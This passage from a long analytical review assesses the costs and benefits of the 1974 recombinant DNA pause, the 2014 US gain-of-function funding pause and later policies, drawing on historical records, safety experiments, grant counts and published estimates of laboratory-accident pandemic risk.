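Cook-Deegan found two breaches of the guidelines, one at UCSF and one involving Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980, Cline tried to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, by giving them blood cells treated with recombinant DNA.

Cline had asked UCLA's ethics committee for permission more than a year earlier, and all four outside experts who reviewed the proposal thought it premature. He treated one patient in Israel and the other in Italy, and the committee rejected his proposal the day after the Italian treatment. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. He resigned as head of his department, the NIH terminated several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain grant applications.

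Cook-Deegan considers Cline's breach of the rules protecting patients far more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines. The guidelines may even have made his plan worse. To avoid review by the university's biosafety committee, Cline had proposed to cut up the DNA so that it no longer counted as recombinant. Cook-Deegan thinks this arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. Genentech also changed its method partly because of the rules, but its new method was safer.

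A third allegation arose in 1977, when an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, an outspoken critic of the guidelines. Investigators concluded that he had followed the rules and that the paperwork had been misplaced, but his recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months in the meantime.

Journalists, rather than formal reports, exposed both of the real breaches. A reporter for *Science* published the UCSF story in September 1977, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the Cline story after rumours spread among blood specialists. Rutter had telephoned an NIH deputy director about the UCSF clones in March 1977, but he testified that they had decided against a formal disclosure. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee first heard about the clones as a rumour that came through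 a technician.

This weakens the claim that everybody observed the 1974 halt, because the halt had even fewer means of detecting a breach. Fredrickson also casts doubt on the claim by reporting that some researchers did not keep an earlier promise to take precautions with hybrid viruses they had received from the NIH. So does a writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory in 1977 and found that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Still, compliance with the halt was probably very high, because only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974, the signatories knew most of the people involved, and the race for insulin had not started.

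Researchers who held back could lose out. Berg's group shelved its tumour virus experiment in 1971, and within two years Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had developed the simpler method that other researchers adopted. Yi notes that Janet Mertz and John Morrow, two students in Berg's group who made essential contributions, never received legal recognition as inventors. Their work might have gone unrecognised anyway, but accounts of the pause usually consider the losses to science as a whole and overlook those to individual researchers.

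### Gains claimed for the pause

Defenders of the pause say that it kept Congress from regulating the field. Congress did consider regulation. A 1977 House resolution proposed prison and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH guidelines, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Neither proposal became law. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, treat the first guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

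Cook-Deegan lists several reasons why the bills failed. The RAC was working and had begun to admit non-scientists, experts increasingly agreed that an accidental disaster was unlikely, the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, and scientists lobbied hard. Of these, only the RAC came out of the pause. He also thinks that if the UCSF breach had become public in the spring of 1977, while Congress was drafting its bills, it might have produced a stricter law.

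The pause may also have helped create the threat of restrictions that it is credited with averting. *Distillations* dates the national controversy to the newspaper reports from Asilomar. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium that lasted until early 1977, and other cities debated restrictions. According to *Trust in Science*, a study of the later debate on germline editing, Berg recalled that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The debate took place, but researchers escaped most of the restrictions. Baltimore believes that "things would have been a lot worse" without the pause. He may be right, but it is also plausible that things would have gone better, because fewer politicians would have taken an interest without the 1974 letter.

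Walters argues that scientists who raised safety questions before anyone was hurt gave the public reason to believe them later. He contrasts them with officials who offered reassurances about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS and about British beef during the mad cow epidemic. The contrast describes the scientists' conduct fairly, but he offers no polls or other evidence that public trust rose. In the short term, the publicity led to protests and lawsuits.

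The case that the pause improved laboratory practice is stronger. Fredrickson describes molecular biologists before the controversy handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many had little training in working with dangerous organisms. The guidelines made better containment a condition of funding. But reform had begun before the halt. An earlier conference at Asilomar, held 18 months before it in January 1973, had discussed mouth pipetting and other hazards of work with tumour viruses.

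After the Cline affair, the RAC also took on a useful role its founders had not planned, as the public forum for reviewing proposals to treat patients with altered genes. It had considered 149 of them by December 1996. Both Cook-Deegan and Walters regard that process as a model for other fields, though Walters is not neutral because he chaired the working group that designed it.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

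The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 prompted several reassessments. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the guidelines a "remarkable success story", while accepting that the original fears appear to have been greatly overstated. They also say that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, which would mean that the legal gap for privately funded research mattered less than critics feared. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the conference's legacy as its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. Yi is more critical and argues that the moratorium, though well meant, failed to deal with the commercial motives that were already changing the field. The anniversary writers mostly debate what kind of precedent Asilomar set, and they do not improve on Walters's estimate of the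 delay.

Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that anybody assessing Asilomar should ignore both the fact that none of the feared hazards had appeared and the wealth of knowledge that the techniques had since produced. That rule works for judging whether the 1975 decision was sensible, but judging what was lost because of it requires those later facts. Many accounts move between the two questions without saying so. Walters, for instance, defends the caution by what people knew in 1975 but estimates the delay with 25 years' hindsight.

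Oral histories also depend on memory. ROHO, the Regional Oral History Office at Berkeley, acknowledges in the preface to its biotechnology interviews that oral history is prone to faulty memory, distance from events and subjectivity, and recommends checking it against other sources. Its interview with Riggs, *City of Hope's Contribution to Early Genentech Research* (2006), took place in 2005, some 28 years after the events. Interviewees are also mostly people who succeeded, so a graduate student who chose another subject in 1976 because of the guidelines is unlikely to have left an oral history.

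Some of the effects may never have been written down. *Tinkering with genes and embryos*, a history of the first genetically modified mice, finds that scientists tended to stop discussing their plans for genetic experiments in public because of the political difficulties. This looks like a chilling effect on discussion, but the research itself may have suffered much less, since talks and review articles from the late 1970s still hint at several plans to modify animals.

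Other countries offer little help as a comparison. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on the rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and Walters notes that the industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their controls at about the same time. A comparison within the field might still work. The guidelines required light containment for some kinds of experiment and very heavy containment for others, so a researcher could compare how fast the two kinds of work grew before and after the rules loosened in January 1979. If the rules caused most of the delay, papers on mammalian and viral DNA should have surged after that date, while papers on bacterial DNA continued to grow at about the same rate.

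## Later tests of whether recombinant DNA was dangerous

The only overall estimate is that the recombinant DNA pause and the rules after it delayed progress by at most two or three years. Whether they prevented any harm depends on how dangerous the experiments were, which nobody had measured when the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976. The drafters acknowledged that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" but not known for certain without experimental data, in a passage that a speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quoted with approval. The advisory committee had more or less voted on the hazards at a December 1975 meeting in California, where, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, members were "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

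### Could the laboratory strain live in people?

Most of the experiments used K-12, a common laboratory strain of *E. coli* that came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. An escaped K-12 bacterium could start an outbreak by settling in somebody's gut and doing harm there, or by passing its plasmid to a hardier gut bacterium before it died.

Two British researchers, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, tested in people whether K-12 could survive in the gut and pass plasmids to other bacteria. Volunteers swallowed K-12 carrying plasmids for antibiotic resistance, which made the strain easy to find in their faeces. The strain disappeared within days, and the plasmids moved to other bacteria rarely or not at all. Fredrickson records that both men presented evidence of this low risk at Asilomar in February 1975.

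Other researchers tried to make K-12 dangerous. They used ordinary bacterial breeding to give it genes that disease-causing bacteria rely on, but they never produced a fully pathogenic strain.

In June 1977 specialists reviewed this work at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some participants thought this summary went too far, because K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a wild strain that survives well in the gut.

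The Falmouth conclusion was probably right, but the feeding tests on volunteers could not establish it alone. If K-12 could colonize one person in fifty, a test on ten people would miss this about four times in five. The case is convincing mainly because the feeding tests agreed with the failed attempts to create a pathogen, and both results have a plausible explanation. During its decades in the laboratory, K-12 had lost surface structures that wild gut bacteria need.

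None of these tests required recombinant DNA, so the 1974 halt did not prevent them. The people writing the rules lacked expertise more than data. Fredrickson wrote that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines especially lacked advice from infection experts, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. One of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too quickly for the participants to absorb them. So part of the caution of 1975 and 1976 came from overlooking existing evidence.

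### The polyoma experiment

Berg had stopped his own experiment for fear of what might happen if a bacterium carried DNA from a tumour virus, and feeding people ordinary plasmids could not test that. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH designed a test using polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents, but is not known to infect people. They planned to put the virus's entire DNA into K-12 and expose mice to the bacteria. Even a slight polyoma infection would cause a mouse to make antibodies, which a blood test would detect.

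Researchers regarded this kind of experiment as a "worst case". If a complete set of viral genes inside a bacterium could not infect the virus's natural host, fragments of the same DNA were unlikely to infect it.

The test needed a maximum-containment laboratory, and the NIH had to finish one first. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that two new facilities were almost ready and that work with animal tumour viruses would start that summer. In May a plaintiff named Mack sued to block the polyoma experiment, which the NIH planned to run at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a former germ warfare centre. The case was on hold until the NIH completed an environmental impact statement in October. A federal judge refused to issue an injunction on 23 February 1978, 43 months after the halt began. Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *Mack v. Califano* (1978), mentions that an injunction would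 have delayed important scientific information.

The researchers published their results in *Science* in 1979. Living bacteria with a single copy of the polyoma virus's DNA infected no mice, whether swallowed or injected. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the DNA joined end to end, an arrangement from which a mouse cell can release a complete viral genome. These bacterial viruses were still far less infectious than polyoma itself.

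For a laboratory studying polyoma, the cloned DNA was safer than the virus, which virologists were already growing. This is good evidence against the particular danger that had worried Berg's colleagues. But the infected mice show that the hazard was not zero and that it depended on how researchers had assembled the DNA. The experiment also tested only one virus. It could not show how dangerous a bacterium with a working toxin gene would be, because that bacterium could cause harm without any virus escaping from it.

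### What millions of uneventful experiments can prove

The largest body of evidence is the record of ordinary research. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) reported that scientists had performed "literally millions of experiments" in twenty years without incident, and that applying the technology had caused no documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer, who had both been early advocates of caution, accepted that the scientists who saw no risk at all in the 1970s had been right. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports three decades without a new epidemic pathogen.

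Statisticians have a simple way to turn a clean record into a limit on the risk. Suppose each of n experiments has the same chance, p, of causing an accident. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of a clean record is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so:

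**p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, after n trials with no accident, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n. For one million experiments, the limit is 3 in a million. In early 1978 Berg could point to only about 250 studies. If each counts as one trial, the limit was 1.2 percent, which would have been an alarming risk of an epidemic.

The limit of 3 in a million is an average over all the experiments, most of which may have been completely safe. Suppose 1,000 of the million belonged to a dangerous type. Having no accidents in those 1,000 would show only that the risk was below about 0.3 percent each, a thousand times the limit for the whole million. If the risk were that high and laboratories did 100 such experiments a year, the chance of an accident would be about one in four every year.

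The 1976 guidelines prohibited the experiments considered most dangerous, such as deliberately cloning the genes for potent toxins. The clean record of the first years therefore comes from work that people already believed was safe enough, and it can't set an upper limit on the risk of experiments that nobody did. Recombinant DNA methods can produce dangerous organisms when researchers set out to make them. In 2011, laboratories used these methods to make H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

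The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an accident. An epidemic of a new disease would have been hard to miss. But one of the original fears was that gut bacteria carrying tumour virus genes would cause cancer, and a few extra cancers years later would be hard to trace to a laboratory where the patients had once worked.

By 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found the early fears about escaping microbes largely ill-founded, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Promise and challenge of genetics*. The office added that this did not make recombinant DNA techniques "totally without risk".

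### Did the precautions prevent anything?

The simplest explanation for the lack of accidents is that the pause had none to prevent. The gradual relaxation of the rules partly tests this, since accidents should have started to appear if strict containment had been preventing them. From January 1979 the NIH exempted many kinds of experiment and reduced the containment required for others, revising the rules about every three months. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools included them in their courses. No accidents followed. For ordinary experiments in *E. coli*, this is strong evidence that the strict containment of 1976 was unnecessary.

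The test is less useful for work that stayed under restriction, because the NIH relaxed the rules where it saw the least danger, and containment might have prevented accidents in the rest. The guidelines also steered researchers towards K-12 and weakened versions of it, which needed nutrients scarce in nature and were sensitive to sunlight and bile acids. If everyone had used hardy gut strains instead, the safety record might have been worse. But K-12 was already the standard laboratory strain before the guidelines, so they deserve only a little of the credit.

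The harm that the episode most likely averted was infection of scientists with ordinary germs, which had nothing to do with recombinant DNA. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI, notes that Berg and the geneticist George Church regard better laboratory safety as one of Asilomar's most important results. More careful habits probably prevented some infections, though nobody seems to have counted them. However, David Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered bioweapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he still considers the more promising weapons.

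### Would the precautions have worked?

A clean record cannot show whether the 1975 precautions would have protected people if the danger had been real. Grace considers two versions of this question. In the first, the experiments are about as dangerous as anyone thought plausible, but the scientists see the same evidence.

She thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat in that case, though the weakened bacteria were less crippled than people believed. How much they would have helped depends on the type of disaster. In her example, organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. This halves the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, the precautions only delay that by about a month.

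That example assumes frequent escapes. If an escape would otherwise have taken a century on average, halving the chance would delay it by another century. Grace points out that someone could study how often harmless organisms escaped after Asilomar to learn which case is closer to the truth, but she did not do so.

In her second version, the danger looks worse to the scientists once they examine it. They could have moved particular experiments into a stricter class or onto the prohibited list, which the system allowed. She doubts they would have closed most of the field because of a shared suspicion. Many of them wanted to keep outside regulators away, and a significant minority believed nobody should ever restrict science.

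Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked that scientists saw the danger in other people's experiments more readily than in their own. Robert Pollack, whose phone call first led Berg to reconsider his tumour virus experiment, says he would probably have rationalised away such concerns about his own research.

Grace's doubt seems justified. Universal compliance with the halt shows that scientists would give up a few experiments for seven months while waiting for a conference, but it is weak evidence that they would have given up a whole field for years with commercial products in sight.

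### Paying for information

Some defenders of the pause accept that it prevented nothing but argue that it was justified by what people knew at the time, because it gave them a chance to learn before anybody did something irreversible. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

The strength of this defence depends on what people learned. The seven-month halt produced little new evidence about the hazard, because the K-12 tests would have gone ahead anyway. It did bring the specialists together and give them a reason to develop the idea of using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which made it easier to resume work. The more important findings came later, under the guidelines, and many came from the research itself. For instance, studies of natural gene exchange weakened the fear that moving DNA between species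 would break a barrier never crossed in nature.

The rules also slowed research into whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, as Fredrickson complained. According to his 1991 account, scientists put off experiments that might be dangerous, though those experiments were eventually needed to find out whether the danger was real. The restrictions therefore helped prolong the uncertainty that had justified them.

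The process for changing the rules made this worse. Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH published its first full plan for assessing the risks in September 1979, more than five years after the halt began and nine months after the first major relaxation. Research under the plan could support later changes to the rules, but it came too late to shorten the strictest period.

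Much of this delay was avoidable. The signatories of the 1974 letter could have asked infection specialists to run larger tests of K-12 immediately, and the NIH could have given the polyoma experiment priority for space in a maximum-containment laboratory. The people who went to court to stop the experiment were understandably worried, since it required making the kind of organism that everybody feared. But mouse polyoma was unlikely to hurt anyone even if it escaped, so the test carried little risk and could teach a great deal. Testing whether an altered influenza virus spreads more easily between people is more dangerous, because the virus researchers would need to make could itself cause an outbreak.

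## Grant records from the pause in gain-of-function funding

The US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments in October 2014, and grant records give a rough idea of what the pause affected. The numbers were small. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, reported that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that pays for most of this work, had written to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. By comparison, NIAID issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year.

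### What stopped and what resumed

Reports from the end of the pause give a higher number. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* counted 21 paused projects. Officials don't seem to have explained the difference, but HHS had warned in November 2014 that the figure of 18 might change. Scientists who received the letters were asked to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments, so projects could be added or dropped. Because the 18 is a count of early letters, 21 is the better estimate of how many projects the pause affected.

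Both figures leave out new work. Under the NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could still apply for grants for gain-of-function studies during the pause. The figures also leave out proposals that scientists decided not to write.

About half of the 21 projects went ahead before the pause ended. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH director Francis Collins counted ten exceptions. Five concerned influenza and five MERS, according to The Blaze (2017), citing the New York Times.

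KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that several scientists heard in mid-December 2014, two months into the pause, that they could resume work on MERS in mice. They wanted an animal for testing vaccines and drugs, because MERS does not make ordinary mice ill. The pause had applied to this work because it covered changes that made a virus more harmful to any mammal. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, told NPR, in a report carried by WFDD, that he was probably making the virus more dangerous to mice.

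Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that the coronavirus work should restart because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. Exceptions formally required an urgent need. The mouse studies could plausibly meet that test, since MERS was killing people at the time, but the episode suggests that the original rule was too broad.

Collins said in December 2017 that the other eleven projects were "probably obsolete" and that scientists who wanted to resume would probably have to start the proposal process again. At least two did get their money back, according to *Research Reviews*, a record kept by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Both were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. During the pause, their funds went to other research under the same awards. The department reviewed the projects in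 2018, and NIAID released the money for the original experiments in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. The pause therefore delayed these experiments for longer than it officially lasted.

### Deciding what the pause covered

A project could also continue if NIH staff decided that the pause did not apply to it. The most disputed case is a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses.

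U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* draws on internal emails that the group, a critic of the NIH, obtained through a lawsuit. In May 2016 EcoHealth told the NIH that its Chinese partners had made two hybrid viruses related to SARS, and proposed further work with those viruses and with hybrids related to MERS. The partners had made the two SARS-related viruses in September 2015, during the pause, without telling the agency beforehand.

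An informal committee of NIH scientists discussed by email whether the pause applied to EcoHealth's work. One member wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered" and thought that only the MERS work had any potential for gain of function, but was satisfied with EcoHealth's promise to stop if a virus became more harmful. On 7 July 2016 the NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, provided that it stopped and reported immediately if any hybrid virus grew ten times better than expected.

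EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had argued that the viruses were not SARS itself, that the parent virus had never been shown to cause human disease, and that earlier research suggested the hybrids would be no more harmful. Others make the narrower argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), that the work did not enhance transmissibility because both the original and the modified viruses could infect human cells. The NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the 2017 framework that replaced it.

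Critics reply that the pause covered work on SARS and MERS viruses and that these hybrids were close enough to count. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor, calls the approval a clear violation. The emails also show that Daszak did not mention a recent finding that viruses in the same group might infect people directly. EcoHealth later reported that one hybrid was far more infectious than its parent virus in mice carrying human genes. The health department suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the work and reported the result. In 2025, the department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

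The mouse result does not prove that the 2016 decision broke the rules, because the rules depended on what people could reasonably anticipate beforehand. The stronger criticism is that the committee relied mostly on the applicant's assurances about both the risk and the safeguards. The viruses in these experiments were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have given rise to it, and nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. But the case shows that the count of 21 is a poor measure of the pause's real scope, which depended on what grantees disclosed and how a few officials interpreted the wording.

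### Careers, displacement and the chilling effect

Shea named three possible harms: late results, scientists leaving the field for lack of money, and research moving to countries with fewer restrictions. The official reviews and press accounts do not measure how far the pause caused any of them. The citation methods used for stem cells would be hard to apply here, because 21 projects, ten of them exempted, would have little visible effect on the literature, and because COVID-19 then transformed publishing on coronaviruses.

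Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* cites a 2023 review that found researchers with American affiliations contributed about half of the world's published gain-of-function studies. The review covers a much wider field than the paused work, and a single share cannot show whether any research moved abroad. Baric worries that restrictions will push virology to less strict countries, but this is a prediction.

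The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from interviews. In a 2023 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments across the profession. Some had stopped proposing such work because reviews were long and secretive. One scientist's proposal to study a mutation already common in circulating coronaviruses had been with health officials for more than a year.

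Troy Sutton, a bird flu researcher, told his wife in 2014 that it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, opened a laboratory at Pennsylvania State University in 2017, and in 2018 proposed a study of whether certain mutations helped a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. According to Sutton, the department's review committee was satisfied in February 2020, subject to a few clarifications, but that summer an NIH official told him the agency would not fund the study and mentioned the public controversy. The NIH later funded a safer version, which he considered less informative. He no longer proposes gain-of-function experiments.

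The official record differs from Sutton's account. ASPR lists one project referred for review in 2019, a network of influenza research centres, and says that the committee found the project's riskiest parts unacceptable as proposed. If Sutton's study was one of those parts, which seems likely from the dates, either the committee was less satisfied than he understood or the record leaves out the clarifications he made. An NIH official told the New York Times that the agency had needed further reviews and had little time left in the financial year.

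The committee reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework: the two left over from the pause, the 2019 referral and one from 2024, which it also turned down. The number may be so low because scientists were avoiding review, or because very few wanted to do this type of experiment, which was also rare before 2014.

Most of this chilling effect came after the pause. The pause seems to have discouraged Sutton less than the later reviews and the politics of COVID-19 did. Politics also affected other kinds of research. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses after two Republican senators objected, although it included no gain-of-function experiments and no work in China. Some officials had their own doubts about the programme's safety, so the senators' objections may not have been the only reason.

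Interviews with people whose work suffered cannot show how common the retreat was. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who has long questioned these experiments, thinks some of it was legitimate, because funding agencies spend public money and should respond to reasonable criticism. On that view, the rules succeed when a virologist drops a dangerous and uninformative project. Delays to work with weakened viruses or with mutations already widespread in nature are harder to defend.

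### How much benefit was at stake

Defenders of gain-of-function research claim mainly that it improves surveillance and vaccine preparation. Sutton told Undark that the 2012 bird flu studies still guide surveillance, and that viruses with the relevant mutations get priority for vaccine development and risk assessment. Lipsitch replies that mutations found in a laboratory may not be the ones that matter in nature. He also argued in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that findings about one strain have limited use because every natural strain is different.

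During the pause, the government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. According to minutes of the federal biosecurity board (NSABB, 2016), the firm concluded that gain-of-function methods were then the only effective way to develop seasonal flu vaccines of sufficient quality and quantity, and that they were uniquely useful for judging which flu viruses might cause a pandemic.

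Inglesby told the board that the study overstated the benefits and mainly reflected the opinions of the research's proponents. His criticism had some basis. When a scientist asked whether Gryphon had interviewed researchers who avoided gain-of-function work, the firm said that everyone it interviewed used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, and that few researchers who used only alternatives had responded. The seasonal vaccine finding is also a poor argument for the most dangerous experiments, since the board's working group thought only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed more oversight.

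Ten years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect and spread, but that sources still disagreed about whether it had led to vaccines or treatments. Of eight experts the auditors interviewed, four said it had helped and four said it had not. One supporter said scientists had used it to grow SARS-CoV-2 quickly for testing a vaccine. A sceptic said companies develop vaccines in response to threats found in nature.

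The even split is weak evidence for either side, because the auditors picked the experts for their range of views. Seven of the 11 journal and book sources they used were commentaries. In counting benefits, critics look for an approved product that came directly from an experiment, while defenders include knowledge that somebody uses years later. The critics' standard excludes much useful basic science, but the defenders' standard is so broad that few experiments could fail it.

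The MERS exceptions matter more than this argument in judging what was lost to the pause. Animals for testing drugs have an obvious practical use, and some of the work on them was delayed only two months, losing about 0.5 percent of its value under the cost-of-delay formula at a 3 percent discount rate. The two bird flu projects were delayed four to five years, a loss of 12 to 14 percent, but people dispute the value of that work.

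### The suspensions of 2025 and the policy of 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covered far more than the 2014 pause, applying to research on any infectious agent or toxin that could produce one of seven types of change, including resistance to useful drugs, and have significant consequences for society. Under the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, the agency ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support everywhere else. It accepted no requests for exceptions.

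Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause did not cover. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

These numbers partly reflect a choice about how to treat doubtful cases. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that NIAID staff had listed projects that might meet the definition and then "inappropriately" removed those they thought did not. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. In 2014, by contrast, the NIH discussed the doubtful cases with the scientists. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) protested that the suspensions hampered the development of treatments and diagnostics, and that the research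 already faced close scrutiny.

A permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that could produce such results may go ahead only if an independent body concludes that it does not meet the policy's definition. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

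| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any biological agent or toxin |
| Way through | Exception for urgent need | None at the NIH | Independent review of potential cases |
| Known scale | 21 projects, 10 exempted | More than 40 awards | Not yet known |
| End | A new policy, after 38 months | Agency guidance and a working review body | No end date; review at least every four years |

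Under the policy, the 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the planned start, but the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 for some of the work. Infectious disease experts warned in the same article that the restrictions could weaken outbreak preparedness. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the ban as protection for American lives.

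The new rules should leave better records than the 2014 pause did. The review body must publish its recommendations every year and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants say involve no such research. Universities and companies with federal life sciences grants must also report relevant work they do with other money, which could reveal some of the research that moves to private funders. Neither the reporting requirement nor the ban applies to companies with no federal grants.

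## Accident data and risk estimates for gain-of-function research

The 2014 funding pause stopped about eleven projects for its full length. Critics of the research most feared a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident. Nobody has shown that gain-of-function research has caused one, so risk estimates have to start from smaller events, mainly infections among laboratory staff.

### From an infected worker to expected deaths

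The best-known estimate is by Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, who published it in support of the pause two months after it began. They considered laboratories that make bird flu viruses able to spread easily between people, and multiplied four numbers:

1. **The amount of work.** One laboratory working for one year is a laboratory-year.
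2. **The chance that a worker catches the virus.** American laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four containment levels, over 2,044 laboratory-years between 2004 and 2010. That is 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.
3. **The chance that the infection spreads out of control.** A simulation of an infected laboratory worker gave 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models gave 5 to 60 percent.
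4. **The deaths if it does.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die. About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 bird flu have died.

The second and third numbers give a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Multiplying that chance by the number of deaths gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people per laboratory-year. The infection rate is the same at both ends of this range, so the whole range comes from the last two steps.

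The paper gives 2 million as the smallest death toll from a pandemic, which looks like a mistake. If 24 percent of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1 percent of them died, about 17 million people would die, and only a number of about that size produces the expected toll of 2,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The estimate might be too high because most such work takes place in laboratories with stricter precautions than ordinary BSL-3, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other containment levels, while the four infections come only from BSL-3.

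### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made one of the ferret-transmissible viruses, responded in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started with the same American accident reports and adjusted them for his own laboratory's precautions. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else far less often than once every 33 billion years.

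Fouchier's highest risk estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, and ten workers instead of an average laboratory | 14 | The reports list no viral infections |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | 65 percent effectiveness of flu vaccine in healthy adults |
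| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80 percent effectiveness in earlier studies |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | His assumption, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts fall to one or none |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments |

Fouchier's estimate includes three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, which together account for a factor of 100,000. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how much each safety measure helps, and called his figures conservative.

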